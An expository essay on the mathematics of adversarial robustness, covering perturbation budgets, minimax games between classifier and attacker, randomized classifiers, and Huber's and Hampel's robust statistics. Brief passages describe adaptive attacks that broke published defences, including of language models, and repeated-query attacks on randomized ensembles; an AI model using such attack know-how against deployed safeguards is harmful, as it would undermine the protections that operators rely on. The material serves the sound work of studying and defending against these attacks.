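A classifier that withstands an average budget also withstands the same budget per input, but one that withstands a per-input budget may fail against the same budget on average. The choice depends on the threat. A per-input limit fits a forger who alters banknotes one at a time, because a cashier will notice a crude change whatever the other notes look like. An average limit fits an opponent with a fixed amount of effort to distribute across inputs, or a gradual change in the conditions under which the pictures are taken.

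When inputs are unbounded, an average budget can also allow a larger loss than a per-picture budget. The two-pixel classifier is a logistic regression, and for such models the worst average loss over a ball of order 1 equals the ordinary loss plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the largest ratio of a change in loss to a change in input. That constant is 3 in the maximum norm, so if brightness had no limits, a radius of 0.1 would give $0.544 + 0.3 = 0.844$, well above the 0.681 of the per-picture attack. The attacker approaches this value by leaving nearly all pictures unchanged and moving a tiny share extremely far. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) uses the same method in a proof to make an expected loss grow without limit while the distribution stays inside a ball of finite order. Limiting pixels to between 0 and 1 rules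 out such large moves, but many other kinds of data have no natural bounds.

### Charging the attacker for distance

The average budget looks harder to handle, because the attacker's choices for different inputs now depend on one another. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, removed this dependence by replacing the budget with a price. Their method minimizes

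$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y) - \gamma\,c(x',x)\big\}\Big],$$

where $c(x',x)$ is the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$, usually the squared distance, and γ is the price per unit of cost. Each input again has its own maximization, and the attacker moves it as long as the extra loss is worth the price.

The penalty γ also gives a bound for any fixed budget. If ρ is the average cost the attacker may incur, then for every γ the worst expected loss is at most γρ plus the expectation above, and the best choice of γ makes this bound exact under mild conditions. For the ten inputs, suppose the loss is 1 for a flipped input and 0 otherwise, the cost is the distance, and γ is 0.625. A flip then increases the expectation only for inputs nearer than 1.6, so the eighth input, at exactly 1.6, contributes nothing. The first seven contribute $(7 - 0.625 \times 5.6)/10 =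 0.35$, and γρ adds $0.625 \times 0.6 = 0.375$. The total is 0.725, the same as the direct count.

Sinha and colleagues had a computational reason for preferring the penalty. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the squared distance from a neural network's loss can make the attacker's maximization concave. If the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input is at most $K$ in every direction, subtracting $\gamma\|x'-x\|^2$ lowers every second derivative by $2\gamma$, so the result is concave once $\gamma$ is greater than $K/2$. In the two-pixel classifier, $K$ is 1.25 in the Euclidean norm, so any $\gamma$ above 0.625 is enough. With $\gamma = 5$ and no fixed radius, the attacker moves the cat by 0.112, exactly to the decision boundary, and the dog by 0.102.

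A high penalty on perturbations weakens the attacker, so the guarantee covers only small perturbations. It also requires a smooth loss, but the most common units in neural networks, called ReLUs, output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so their slope jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks of such units, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and they recommend smoother units. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their penalty was high enough to make the inner problem concave for 98 percent of the training pictures. All the adversarially trained networks they compared kept at least 99 percent accuracy on unaltered digits. Their network matched or beat the others against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training,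 about the same as other adversarial methods.

They call their bound a certificate, but it limits an average loss and does not prove that any particular prediction is safe. It also covers per-input attacks, because the average budget allows everything that the per-input budget does, but it can be very loose. For the ten inputs, it guarantees an error rate of at most 72.5 percent when the true rate is 30 percent. They also concede that the version for new data, which depends on the size of the model, may be too loose for security-critical use.

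Per-input attacks remain standard in practice, but the theory has mostly developed around average budgets. Kuhn and colleagues warn in their 2025 *Acta Numerica* survey that the ∞-Wasserstein distance needs separate treatment because its transport problem is not convex, whereas the problem for finite orders is linear in the transport plan. Work also continues on the missing part of Wald's problem, the step from a finite sample to the true distribution, for example in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026).

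## Does it matter whether the classifier or the attacker moves first?

In adversarial training the classifier moves first and the attacker responds. Reversing the order gives a different problem, in which the attacker commits to a plan of attack and the classifier adapts to it. If $R(\theta, m)$ is the risk of classifier θ under plan $m$, then

$$\max_{m}\min_{\theta} R(\theta,m)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\max_{m} R(\theta,m).$$

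Moving second never hurts, because it allows a response to what the other player has done. For any classifier θ′ and any plan $m'$, the lowest risk that any classifier achieves against $m'$ is at most $R(\theta', m')$, which is at most the highest risk that any plan inflicts on θ′. So the highest risk the attacker can guarantee by moving first is at most the lowest maximum risk the classifier can guarantee by moving first. The difference between these two risks is the duality gap.

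### A game that a coin toss improves

A simple example has one picture of a cat, two classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and two allowed perturbations, $a$ and $b$. Perturbation $a$ fools only $f_1$, and $b$ fools only $f_2$. The classifier's loss is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails.

| | Perturbation $a$ | Perturbation $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 1 |

The loss is 1 if the classifier's owner must pick first, because the attacker sees the choice, and 0 if the attacker must pick first. If the owner instead picks at random, choosing $f_1$ with probability $p$, perturbation $a$ works with probability $p$ and $b$ with probability $1-p$. The attacker will use whichever is more likely to work, so the owner does best with $p = 1/2$, which lowers the expected loss from 1 to 1/2. An attacker who must move first can also toss a coin, which guarantees an expected loss of at least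 1/2. The order of moves therefore doesn't matter when both sides can randomize.

John von Neumann's 1928 theorem covers every zero-sum game with finitely many choices. If $A$ is the table of losses and $p$ and $q$ are the players' probabilities, the expected loss is $p^{\top}Aq$, and

$$\min_{p}\max_{q}\,p^{\top}Aq=\max_{q}\min_{p}\,p^{\top}Aq.$$

Maurice Sion extended the result to infinite sets of choices in 1958. In its simplest form, his theorem says that the minimax and maximin values are equal when the loss is continuous, convex in the minimizer's choice and concave in the maximizer's, both sets of choices are convex, and at least one is compact. Random choices help because the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, and a linear function is both convex and concave.

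Neither theorem applies directly to neural networks, because their loss lacks the required shape. The "saddle point problem" of Mądry and colleagues may therefore have no saddle point. A saddle point exists only if the gap is zero and each side has a strategy that attains its optimum. The table above has no saddle point among fixed choices, because one side can always do better by switching. From $f_1$ and $a$, the owner switches to $f_2$, the attacker switches to $b$, the owner returns to $f_1$, and the attacker returns to $a$.

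A real attacker can usually see the trained model, or at least query it, and so moves second. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and co-workers tuned their attacks to 12 recent defences of language models and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of those defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A defender should therefore care about the min-max value, whatever the gap between it and the max-min value. The gap still indicates whether randomizing the classifier could lower the min-max value.

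The coin helps only if the attacker cannot predict how it will land. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. The paper acknowledges that other researchers let the attacker try $N$ times and count one success as a win. In the game above, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 2^{-10}$, or about 99.9 percent. Randomizing therefore offers some protection to a car that passes a tampered road sign once, but almost none to a spam filter that attackers can test repeatedly.

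### Why the existence results seem to conflict

Three results on adversarial classification appear to contradict one another because their assumptions differ. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proved that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no saddle point between a fixed classifier and a fixed attack. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, found that the duality gap is zero when the classifier may be random. Pydi and Jog proved that a pure equilibrium does exist.

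| Result | Classifier | Attacker | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Fixed; the sign of any continuous function; two classes | Moves each input at most ε and pays for changes | No saddle point |
| Meunier and colleagues | A random draw from any given family; bounded loss, upper semi-continuous in the input | Moves each input at most ε, possibly at random | No duality gap; a saddle point if the family is finite |
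| Pydi and Jog | Fixed; any measurable decision region; two classes; error rate as the loss | Moves each input at most ε, possibly at random | A saddle point, for inputs that are lists of real numbers |

An example from Meunier and colleagues can test all three. Each picture is a single number. All dogs are at 0, half the cats are at −1 and half at 1, cats and dogs are equally common, and the attacker may move each picture by at most 1. Classifier $f_1$ labels pictures "cat" only to the left of −0.5, and $f_2$ only to the right of 0.5. Without an attacker, each mislabels a quarter of the pictures. Under attack, each mislabels all of them, because the attacker moves the cats to 0 and the dogs to where the classifier labels pictures "cat". Choosing between $f_1$ and $f_2$ by coin toss lowers the risk to 3/4, since the attacker has to move each dog left or right without knowing which classifier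 will label it. An attacker who moves first can also guarantee 3/4 against this pair by moving dogs left or right at random.

But a classifier that always answers "dog" does better than the coin toss, because it mislabels only half the pictures whether or not the attacker moves them. No classifier can improve on that, because the attacker can move every cat to 0, where cats and dogs look identical. These two strategies form a saddle point in which neither side randomizes, as Pydi and Jog's work suggests.

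Their general argument pairs cats with dogs that are at most 2ε away. The attacker can move both members of a pair to the midpoint between them, where any classifier mislabels at least one. When the classes are equally common, the lowest possible risk is half the largest share of cats that one can pair with dogs in this way. Using a tool that Huber and Volker Strassen had developed for robust statistics, Pydi and Jog show that some classifier always attains this risk in Euclidean space. In more general spaces, they prove only that the lowest risk is the same whether the classifier or the attacker moves first, so classifiers may come arbitrarily close to it without any reaching it.

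For two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show how to remove the randomness. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a random classifier answers "cat" at $x$. Each threshold α between 0 and 1 defines a fixed classifier that answers "cat" wherever $h(x) > α$. Averaged over all thresholds, the risk of these fixed classifiers under attack is no higher than that of the random one, so at least one of them does as well. In the example, $h$ is 1/2 outside the middle strip and 0 inside it. Thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that answers "cat" on both sides of the strip, with a risk of 1 under attack. The other thresholds give the classifier that always answers "dog", with a risk of 1/2. The average risk is 3/4, the same as the coin toss's.

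However, the thresholded classifier may lie outside the family that the designer can train. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe four points on which no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3 under attack, while an even mixture of two linear classifiers achieves 1/4. They also show that a mixture's risk is the average risk of its members minus a gain. To find the gain, they take the probability that the drawn classifier is vulnerable to some perturbation of a picture, subtract the highest probability that any single perturbation fools it, and average this difference over all pictures. In the cat and dog example, the difference is $1 - 1/2$ for dogs and zero for cats, so the mixture gains 1/4. If the members' decision boundaries are parallel, one perturbation fools every vulnerable member and the mixture gains nothing.

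An extreme example has a single picture and a circle of linear classifiers, each fooled by exactly one perturbation. An attacker can fool any fixed classifier in the circle, but a classifier drawn at random is almost surely correct whichever perturbation the attacker chooses, so randomizing lowers the risk from 1 to 0. However, a classifier that gives every input that picture's label also has a risk of 0. The benefit of randomizing therefore depends on how limited the family of classifiers is, and nobody knows this in advance for the networks people train.

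### What changes when attacks cost something

In the equilibrium of the cat and dog example, the attacker moves the cats even though this achieves nothing against a classifier that always answers "dog" and so already mislabels them. Pinot and colleagues regard such equilibria as pathological and penalize the attacker, either for each picture changed or for the distance moved.

Suppose the payoff is the risk minus a penalty of 0.1 for each picture the attacker changes. Against a classifier that always answers "dog", the attacker now changes nothing. But if the attacker changes nothing, the owner does better by answering "cat" at −1 and 1, which makes attacking worthwhile again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. An owner who moves first with a fixed classifier can hold the payoff to 0.50, while an attacker who moves first can guarantee only 0.45. Randomizing the classifier closes this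 gap too. If it answers "cat" outside the middle strip 10 percent of the time and "dog" otherwise, no attack raises the risk by more than its penalty, and the payoff is 0.45.

The 2020 and 2022 results are both correct, and in this example they are close. The gap is half the penalty for an attack and shrinks to zero with it. Pinot and colleagues draw the stronger conclusions that the gap is always positive when attacks are penalized and that adversarial training can never achieve a perfect defence. The absence of an equilibrium does not by itself prove a gap, since the two values can agree even when no strategy attains one of them.

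The defender also needs to randomize when the attacker prefers some attacks to others. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a spammer or intruder whose reward depends on the attack and who is penalized if caught, while the defender is also penalized for false alarms. Suppose one kind of message earns the spammer 10 and another earns 8, and the spammer loses 5 if caught. The defender loses whatever the spammer gains, plus 4 in lost legitimate mail for each kind it blocks. With no blocking, the defender loses 10. If it always blocks the more profitable kind, the spammer switches to the other and the defender loses $8 + 4 = 12$. If it blocks the more profitable kind 40 percent of the time, both kinds are worth 8 to the spammer and the defender loses $8 + 1.6 = 9.6$. They prove that the defender in their game must randomize,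 but only among rules that block every attack whose reward exceeds some threshold.

### More than two classes

The recipe for removing randomness fails with three classes. Suppose a cat, a dog and a fox are equally likely and lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9, and the attacker can move each by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. The attacker can move any two to the same point, but not all three, because the centre of the triangle is about 1.097 from each corner. A fixed classifier can classify only one animal correctly under every attack, because it must give that animal's label to every point the attacker can move it to, including points the other two can reach. The best fixed risk is therefore 2/3. A classifier that tosses a coin between their labels wherever two animals can meet is right at least half the time on each, so its risk is 1/2.

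Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study such configurations in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. They identify three structural conditions that the data must satisfy for randomness to help, and construct distributions on which it significantly reduces the optimal risk. These distributions are discrete and built for the purpose, so how often photographs satisfy the conditions is still an open question.

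The value of the game can also jump. If the triangle's sides shrink from 1.74 to 1.73, all three animals can meet at the centre and the optimal risk rises from 1/2 to 2/3. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the optimal risk is 2/3 for one distribution and 1/3 for every member of a sequence approaching it. Anyone who estimates the optimal risk from a finite sample has to account for such jumps.

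### From error rates to the losses used in training

Training minimizes a smoother substitute for the error rate, called a surrogate, such as the logistic loss. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, proved that the results of Pydi and Jog also hold for a very general class of surrogates. They offer the theorem as an explanation of transfer attacks, which succeed against models the attacker has never seen. If the gap is zero, a single attack, chosen without looking at the classifier, gives every classifier at least the optimal risk.

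*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) then derives the equality for error rates from the equality for surrogates. The proof uses a surrogate that is never below the error count but has the same lowest achievable value against the worst pair of attacked distributions. Let $f^*$ be the score function that minimizes this surrogate under attack. The lowest error rate against that pair is at most the error rate of $f^*$ under attack, which is at most its surrogate loss under attack. By the minimax theorem, this loss equals the lowest surrogate loss against the pair, which is also the lowest error rate against the pair. The first and last quantities are the same, so all of them are equal.

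Even when the gap is zero, the surrogate loss can be a poor guide to the error rate. Meunier and colleagues show that the gap is zero without random classifiers when the loss and the set of parameters are both convex, as with the two-pixel classifier, but that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack. In the cat and dog example, a score of zero everywhere attains the lowest possible logistic loss under attack, $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. A score that switches rapidly between tiny positive and negative values can come arbitrarily close to that loss, yet the attacker can make it wrong on every picture, whereas always answering "dog" is wrong on half.

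Until recently, the exact calculations for several classes covered only the error rate. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends them to convex losses, including cross-entropy, which most training uses. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. The classifier can be any measurable function from inputs to probabilities, so the lowest possible loss is a lower bound on the loss of every network. For a finite set of examples, computing this bound is a finite convex problem. In the triangle, the lower bound on cross-entropy is $\log 2$. The lower bound on the error rate, 1/2, also holds for cross-entropy but is weaker.

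### Have randomized classifiers helped in practice?

In an early experiment, Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially, trained a second on attacks against the first, and chose between them at random with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the mixture kept 55 percent accuracy under an attack adapted to it, against 42 percent for adversarial training alone. Accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from 83 to 80 percent. Meunier and colleagues reported a gain of just over one percentage point on the same data. Their mixtures of two, three and four networks took about 4, 8 and 12 times as long to train, which they thought made it difficult to draw precise conclusions.

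Mixtures are hard to test, and a weak test makes the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose moving a picture left fools one network and moving it right fools the other. An attack that follows the gradient of the average loss may not move the picture at all, because the two networks' gradients can cancel, although either move would succeed half the time. Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag examined the problem in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) and called for better ways of training such mixtures. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite that work as showing that the training methods of both Pinot's and Meunier's groups are inadequate. In 2018, Anish Athalye and co-workers had already broken most of the defences of their time, including some whose apparent strength came from random gradients.

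Some designers want to remove randomness even where it works, so that a system always gives the same input the same label. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) does this for classifiers that add random noise to each input. It fixes enough random draws in advance, reuses them for every input, and proves that with high probability the resulting classifier's adversarial loss is close to that of the random one. This suggests that randomness is more useful for designing or analysing a classifier than as a secret kept from an attacker.

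### Decisions that wait for the data

Robust optimization has its own version of the question about who moves first. In the basic form, the planner fixes every decision before the uncertain data come to light. Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski and two co-workers studied problems in 2004 in which some decisions can wait. If $x$ is the decision taken now, $y$ the one that can wait, and ζ the uncertain data from the set $Z$, the two forms require

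$$\exists\,x,y\;\;\forall\,\zeta\in Z:\; A(\zeta)x+By\le b(\zeta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists\,x\;\;\forall\,\zeta\in Z\;\;\exists\,y:\; A(\zeta)x+By\le b(\zeta).$$

The version on the right is the adjustable robust counterpart. Letting $y$ depend on ζ is the same as letting the player who chooses $y$ move second.

Suppose a firm supplies two shops whose combined demand is always 100 units, and the first shop's demand can be anywhere from 20 to 80. If the firm must fix both deliveries in advance, it needs 80 units for each shop, 160 in total. If it can keep the stock in a warehouse until it knows the demands, 100 units are enough. The adjustable problem is often computationally intractable, because the later decision $y$ may be any function of the uncertain data ζ. Ben-Tal and his co-workers therefore restricted $y$ to affine rules, $y = y_0 + W\zeta$, and chose the coefficients $y_0$ and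 $W$ in advance. In important cases, standard methods can solve the resulting problem efficiently. The restriction does not increase the stock needed in the two-shop example, because delivering exactly what each shop needs is already an affine rule.

Some defences of neural networks also act after the data arrive, by cleaning up a suspicious picture before classifying it or by adjusting the network's parameters to the incoming pictures. They differ from adjustable optimization because the firm sees the true demand before it ships, while the defence sees only the altered picture, and neither the original nor the perturbation. In the cat and dog example, a picture at 0 may be an untouched dog or a displaced cat, and no amount of computation can tell which. A defence that uses only the current picture and no random numbers is a fixed function of the input, however elaborate. An attacker who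 knows the procedure still moves second, and the lower bounds for arbitrary classifiers still apply.

Francesco Croce and co-workers tested several such defences in 2022 and found that none significantly improved on a fixed classifier. Some weakened the network they were meant to protect and also increased the computation needed for each prediction.

Waiting helps when the defence can learn about the disturbance from the incoming pictures. A badly calibrated camera shifts every picture in the same way, so the defence can estimate the shift from a few dozen pictures and undo it, much as the firm observes its demand. An attacker who perturbs each picture separately leaves no common shift to estimate, and one who controls part of the batch can distort the estimate.

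## What did Huber's robust statistics protect against?

The mean and the standard deviation are the best summaries of exactly normal data, and statisticians long took that as a reason to use them on data that were only roughly normal. In 1920 Ronald Fisher used this argument against the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who preferred to measure spread by the mean deviation, the average absolute distance from the centre. Fisher showed that on exactly normal data the mean deviation needs 100 observations to match the precision the standard deviation reaches with 88.

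In 1960 John Tukey worked out what happens when the data are slightly off. In his model, an observation comes from the standard normal distribution with probability $1-\eta$ and from a normal distribution three times as wide with probability η. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reports that the mean deviation overtakes the standard deviation once η reaches 0.0018. Two wide observations in a thousand are enough to make Eddington right. (Stigler (2010) gives the threshold as 0.8 percent, but Hampel's figure includes a correction by Huber, and the variance formulas bear it out.)

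The sample mean loses efficiency a little more slowly as η grows. Its variance in Tukey's model is $(1+8\eta)/n$ for a sample of size $n$, so at η = 0.1 its efficiency is down to about 70 percent, and it is no more precise than the median. If the lowest and highest 6 percent of the values are dropped first, the mean stays at least about 95 percent efficient for every η up to 0.1.

Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with seeing that the danger comes from departures from normality that people can barely detect, because they notice data that are far from normal. Such departures are common. Hampel collected reports of gross errors in engineering, industrial, medical and seismological data, including a spot check in a clinic that found 8 to 12 percent. He concluded that data typically contain 5 to 10 percent wrong values.

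### Clipping the distances

Tukey had shown the problem for one kind of contamination. Huber's 1964 model allows a whole class of them. Each observation is an unknown centre plus an error with the distribution

$$F = (1-\eta)\,\Phi + \eta\,G,$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution and $G$ is any distribution symmetric around zero. Most observations are therefore untouched and the rest can be anything, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes every input a little.

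Huber looked for the best estimate of the centre among what he called M-estimators. Such an estimator picks the value $T$ that solves

$$\sum_i \psi(x_i - T) = 0,$$

where the score function ψ sets how hard an observation pulls on the estimate from a given distance. If $\psi(u)=u$, the pull grows with distance and $T$ is the mean. If ψ(u) is just the sign of $u$, every observation pulls equally hard and $T$ is the median. Huber's estimator lies between the two. Its score function is $u$ up to a limit $k$ and stays at $k$ or $-k$ beyond it.

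Hampel's survey includes a data set from 1905, when Cushny and Peebles measured how much two drugs prolonged sleep. Textbooks later reprinted their results as an example of normal data. For ten patients, the differences between the drugs, in hours, are 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. The mean is 1.58 and the median is 1.30. A robust estimate of the spread, based on the median distance from the median, is 0.59 hours. With $k$ at 1.40 times that, or 0.83 hours, Huber's estimate is 1.38. The value 0.0 pulls the estimate down by 0.83, the values 2.4 and 4.6 each pull it up by 0.83, and the other seven together pull it down by 0.83, so the pulls balance. If a clerk had typed 46 instead of 4.6, the mean would be 5.72 and Huber's estimate would still be 1.38.

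### Why clipping is minimax

In large samples of size $n$, the variance of an M-estimator is approximately $V(\psi,F)/n$, with

$$V(\psi,F)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_F[\psi^2]}{\big(\mathbb{E}_F[\psi']\big)^2}.$$

For the mean, $V$ is the ordinary variance, which a wide enough $G$ can make arbitrarily large. Huber set up a game in which the statistician picks ψ to make $V$ small and Nature picks $G$ to make it large. This game has a saddle point without randomization, unlike some games between classifiers and attackers.

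Nature's half of it is the least favourable distribution $F_0$. Writing φ for the normal density, its density is

$$f_0(x)=\begin{cases}(1-\eta)\,\varphi(x), & |x|\le k,\\ (1-\eta)\,\varphi(k)\,e^{-k(|x|-k)}, & |x|>k.\end{cases}$$

It is normal in the middle and exponential in the tails. The total probability must be 1, and this ties $k$ to η:

$$\frac{1}{1-\eta}=2\Phi(k)-1+\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}.$$

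The statistician's part of the minimax solution is the score function of the maximum likelihood estimator for $F_0$, $\psi_0=-f_0'/f_0$. This function equals $x$ in the middle and $\pm k$ in the tails, so it is the clipped score.

Neither side can gain by moving alone. Suppose first that the statistician keeps $\psi_0$. Under $F_0$, all the contamination lies beyond $k$, where $\psi_0^2$ has its largest possible value, $k^2$, and $\psi_0'$ has its smallest, zero. No other $G$ can make the numerator of $V$ larger or the denominator smaller. Now suppose that Nature keeps $F_0$. Integration by parts turns $\mathbb{E}_{F_0}[\psi']$ into $\mathbb{E}_{F_0}[\psi\psi_0]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

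$$V(\psi,F_0)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{F_0}[\psi^2]}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{F_0}[\psi\psi_0]\big)^2}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{F_0}[\psi_0^2]}=V(\psi_0,F_0),$$

so no other score function does better. The result is the same kind of argument that showed Wald's estimate of a proportion to be minimax, with $F_0$ in the place of the least favourable prior.

Solving the equation for $k$ gives the following values. A variance of 1 is what the mean achieves on uncontaminated data.

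| Share of contamination η | Clipping point $k$ | Variance on exactly normal data | Worst-case variance | Worst-case variance of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.945 | 1.012 | 1.065 | 1.603 |
| 5% | 1.399 | 1.047 | 1.256 | 1.740 |
| 10% | 1.140 | 1.081 | 1.490 | 1.939 |

Protecting against 5 percent of bad data raises the variance by less than 5 percent if the data turn out to be clean. This is a much better tradeoff than the minimax estimate of a proportion offers.

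Huber was surprised that the worst tails are only exponential. But heavier tails would put more errors far from the rest of the data, where they are easy to recognize. Under $F_0$ with η = 5 percent, about 20 percent of the observations lie more than 1.40 from the centre, and three in four of those are good. Discarding them all would waste much of the data, while trusting them all would let the errors in.

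The shape of the tails does depend on the normal centre. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) gives the theorem for any symmetric centre whose density has a concave logarithm. For other centres, *Minimax Variance M-Estimators in ε-Contamination Models* (Collins and Wiens, 1985) found cases where the worst contamination lies in two bands, at a moderate distance on either side of the middle, with none in the far tails.

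### Hampel's derivative

Frank Hampel took a different approach in his 1968 thesis. He asked how far an estimate moves when a tiny share $t$ of the data lands on a single point $x$. If $T(F)$ is the value the estimator settles on when the data follow $F$, and $\Delta_x$ puts all its probability on $x$, the influence function is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)=\lim_{t\to0}\frac{T\big((1-t)F+t\Delta_x\big)-T(F)}{t}.$$

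For normal data centred at zero, the influence function of the mean is $x$, so a single point can shift the mean by any amount. For the median, it is 1.25 to the right of zero and −1.25 to the left. For any M-estimator, it is proportional to the score function, and for Huber's estimator with $k=1.40$ it levels off at ±1.67. If 1 percent of the data goes to infinity, Huber's estimate shifts by about 0.017 standard deviations.

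The largest absolute value of the influence function is the gross-error sensitivity, γ. Hampel's optimality problem is to find the estimator with the lowest variance on exactly normal data among those whose γ stays within a chosen bound. There is no opponent and no worst distribution in this problem, yet its solution is again Huber's clipped score. The lecture notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* explain the coincidence with the formula

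$$\max_F V(\psi,F)=\frac{V(\psi,\Phi)}{1-\eta}+\frac{\eta\,\gamma^2}{(1-\eta)^2},$$

which holds for any nondecreasing score. Hampel puts a limit on γ, while Huber's game charges a price for it, and each limit corresponds to some price. At η = 5 percent the two terms are 1.102 and 0.154, which add up to the 1.256 in the table.

The notes call Huber's problem "just a nice mathematical elaboration" and find the deeper statistical meaning in Hampel's. That seems harsh to me, because a statistician can guess the share of bad data from experience but has no obvious way to choose a bound on γ. Hampel's method does apply more widely. It doesn't require symmetric contamination, and truncating the maximum likelihood score also works for estimating a spread.

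The influence function is a derivative, so it describes only the effect of small amounts of contamination. For large amounts, Hampel used the breakdown point, the share of gross errors an estimator can tolerate before they can move its value arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, α for a mean that trims a share α from each end, and one half for the median in large samples. With ten patients, four bad values cannot make the median arbitrarily large, but five can. Huber compared these measures to the stability of a bridge, where the influence function gives the effect of a tiny load and the breakdown point gives the load at which the bridge collapses.

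The breakdown point does not measure how good the estimate is before it collapses. Huber warned in 2002 that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50 percent is as foolish as accepting one below 5 percent.

Hampel also proposed score functions that return smoothly to zero, so that a distant value has no effect on the estimate. On the sleep data, one of these gives 1.29. In simulations at Princeton in 1970 and 1971, which compared about 70 estimators, such functions did better than Huber's when the data contained distant outliers. This is consistent with the minimax theorem, which ranks estimators by their performance against $F_0$-like contamination, which is hard to detect. Doing well against errors that are easy to spot does not improve an estimator's rank.

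### Errors that all fall on one side

The assumption that $G$ is symmetric drew the sharpest criticism. Hampel wrote in 1973 that it was made for mathematical convenience. Under symmetric contamination, an M-estimator with an odd score function still estimates the correct centre, so only its variance matters. But real errors are often asymmetric. A faulty scale may read too high every time, and someone who corrupts data on purpose has good reason to shift them in one direction.

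Suppose 5 percent of the data are errors far to the right. Huber's estimator with $k=1.40$ then converges to a value about 0.088 standard deviations above the true centre, and more data does not remove this bias. The bias exceeds the standard error once the sample has more than about 160 observations. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated the effect on confidence intervals that ignore bias. With 10 percent of the data placed at the value 4, intervals that should contain the true centre 95 percent of the time did so 91 percent of the time with 20 observations, 67 percent with 100, and 39 percent with 200.

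Huber had one reply in the 1964 paper itself. If $G$ may be any distribution, and the goal is the smallest possible worst-case bias in large samples, the best translation-invariant estimator is the median. (Translation-invariant means that adding a constant to every observation adds it to the estimate.) The median's bias is largest when all the errors lie on one side, and then equals

$$b=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\eta)}\right),$$

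or 0.066 for η = 5 percent and 0.140 for 10 percent. To see why nothing beats this, take one distribution that could have arisen in two ways: from a normal distribution centred at 0 with errors on the right, or from one centred at $2b$ with errors on the left. The data look identical in both cases, so any estimator gives the same answer and misses one of the two centres by at least $b$. The attacker who moves a cat and a dog to the same midpoint exploits the same ambiguity.

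Fraiman and colleagues gave a fuller reply by letting $G$ be arbitrary and minimizing the worst-case width of a confidence interval, which depends on both bias and variance. Their optimal score function has a complicated formula, but in every case they computed, Huber's clipped score with a smaller $k$ approximated it extremely well. For 95 percent intervals and η = 5 percent, the best $k$ is 0.84 with 100 observations and 0.55 with 500, compared with 1.40 in the symmetric theory. As the sample grows, the variance shrinks but the bias remains, so the best estimator moves towards the median. The criticism therefore undermines Huber's constants and the intervals people built on them much more than clipping itself.

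### Testing between two approximate distributions

In 1965 Huber applied the same idea to deciding which of two distributions produced the data. This is close to classification, where the two distributions might be those of cats and dogs. When the densities $p_0$ and $p_1$ are known exactly, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the test with the fewest misses for a given rate of false alarms. This test multiplies together the likelihood ratios $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ of the observations and compares the product with a threshold.

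One bad observation can reverse the result of a likelihood ratio test. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be normal with variance 1 and means −1 and 1. The log-likelihood ratio for an observation $x$ is then $2x$. Nine observations at 0.5 contribute a total of 9 in favour of $p_1$, but a tenth misrecorded as −10 contributes −20, so the test picks $p_0$.

Huber's robust test clips each ratio between a lower and an upper bound. If a share η = 5 percent of either distribution may be arbitrary contamination, the bounds in this example are about 1/6.65 and 6.65. The bad observation can then subtract no more than 1.89, so the total is 7.1 and the test picks $p_1$. The benefit comes from combining several observations, since clipping never changes the decision when there is only one observation and the threshold lies between the bounds.

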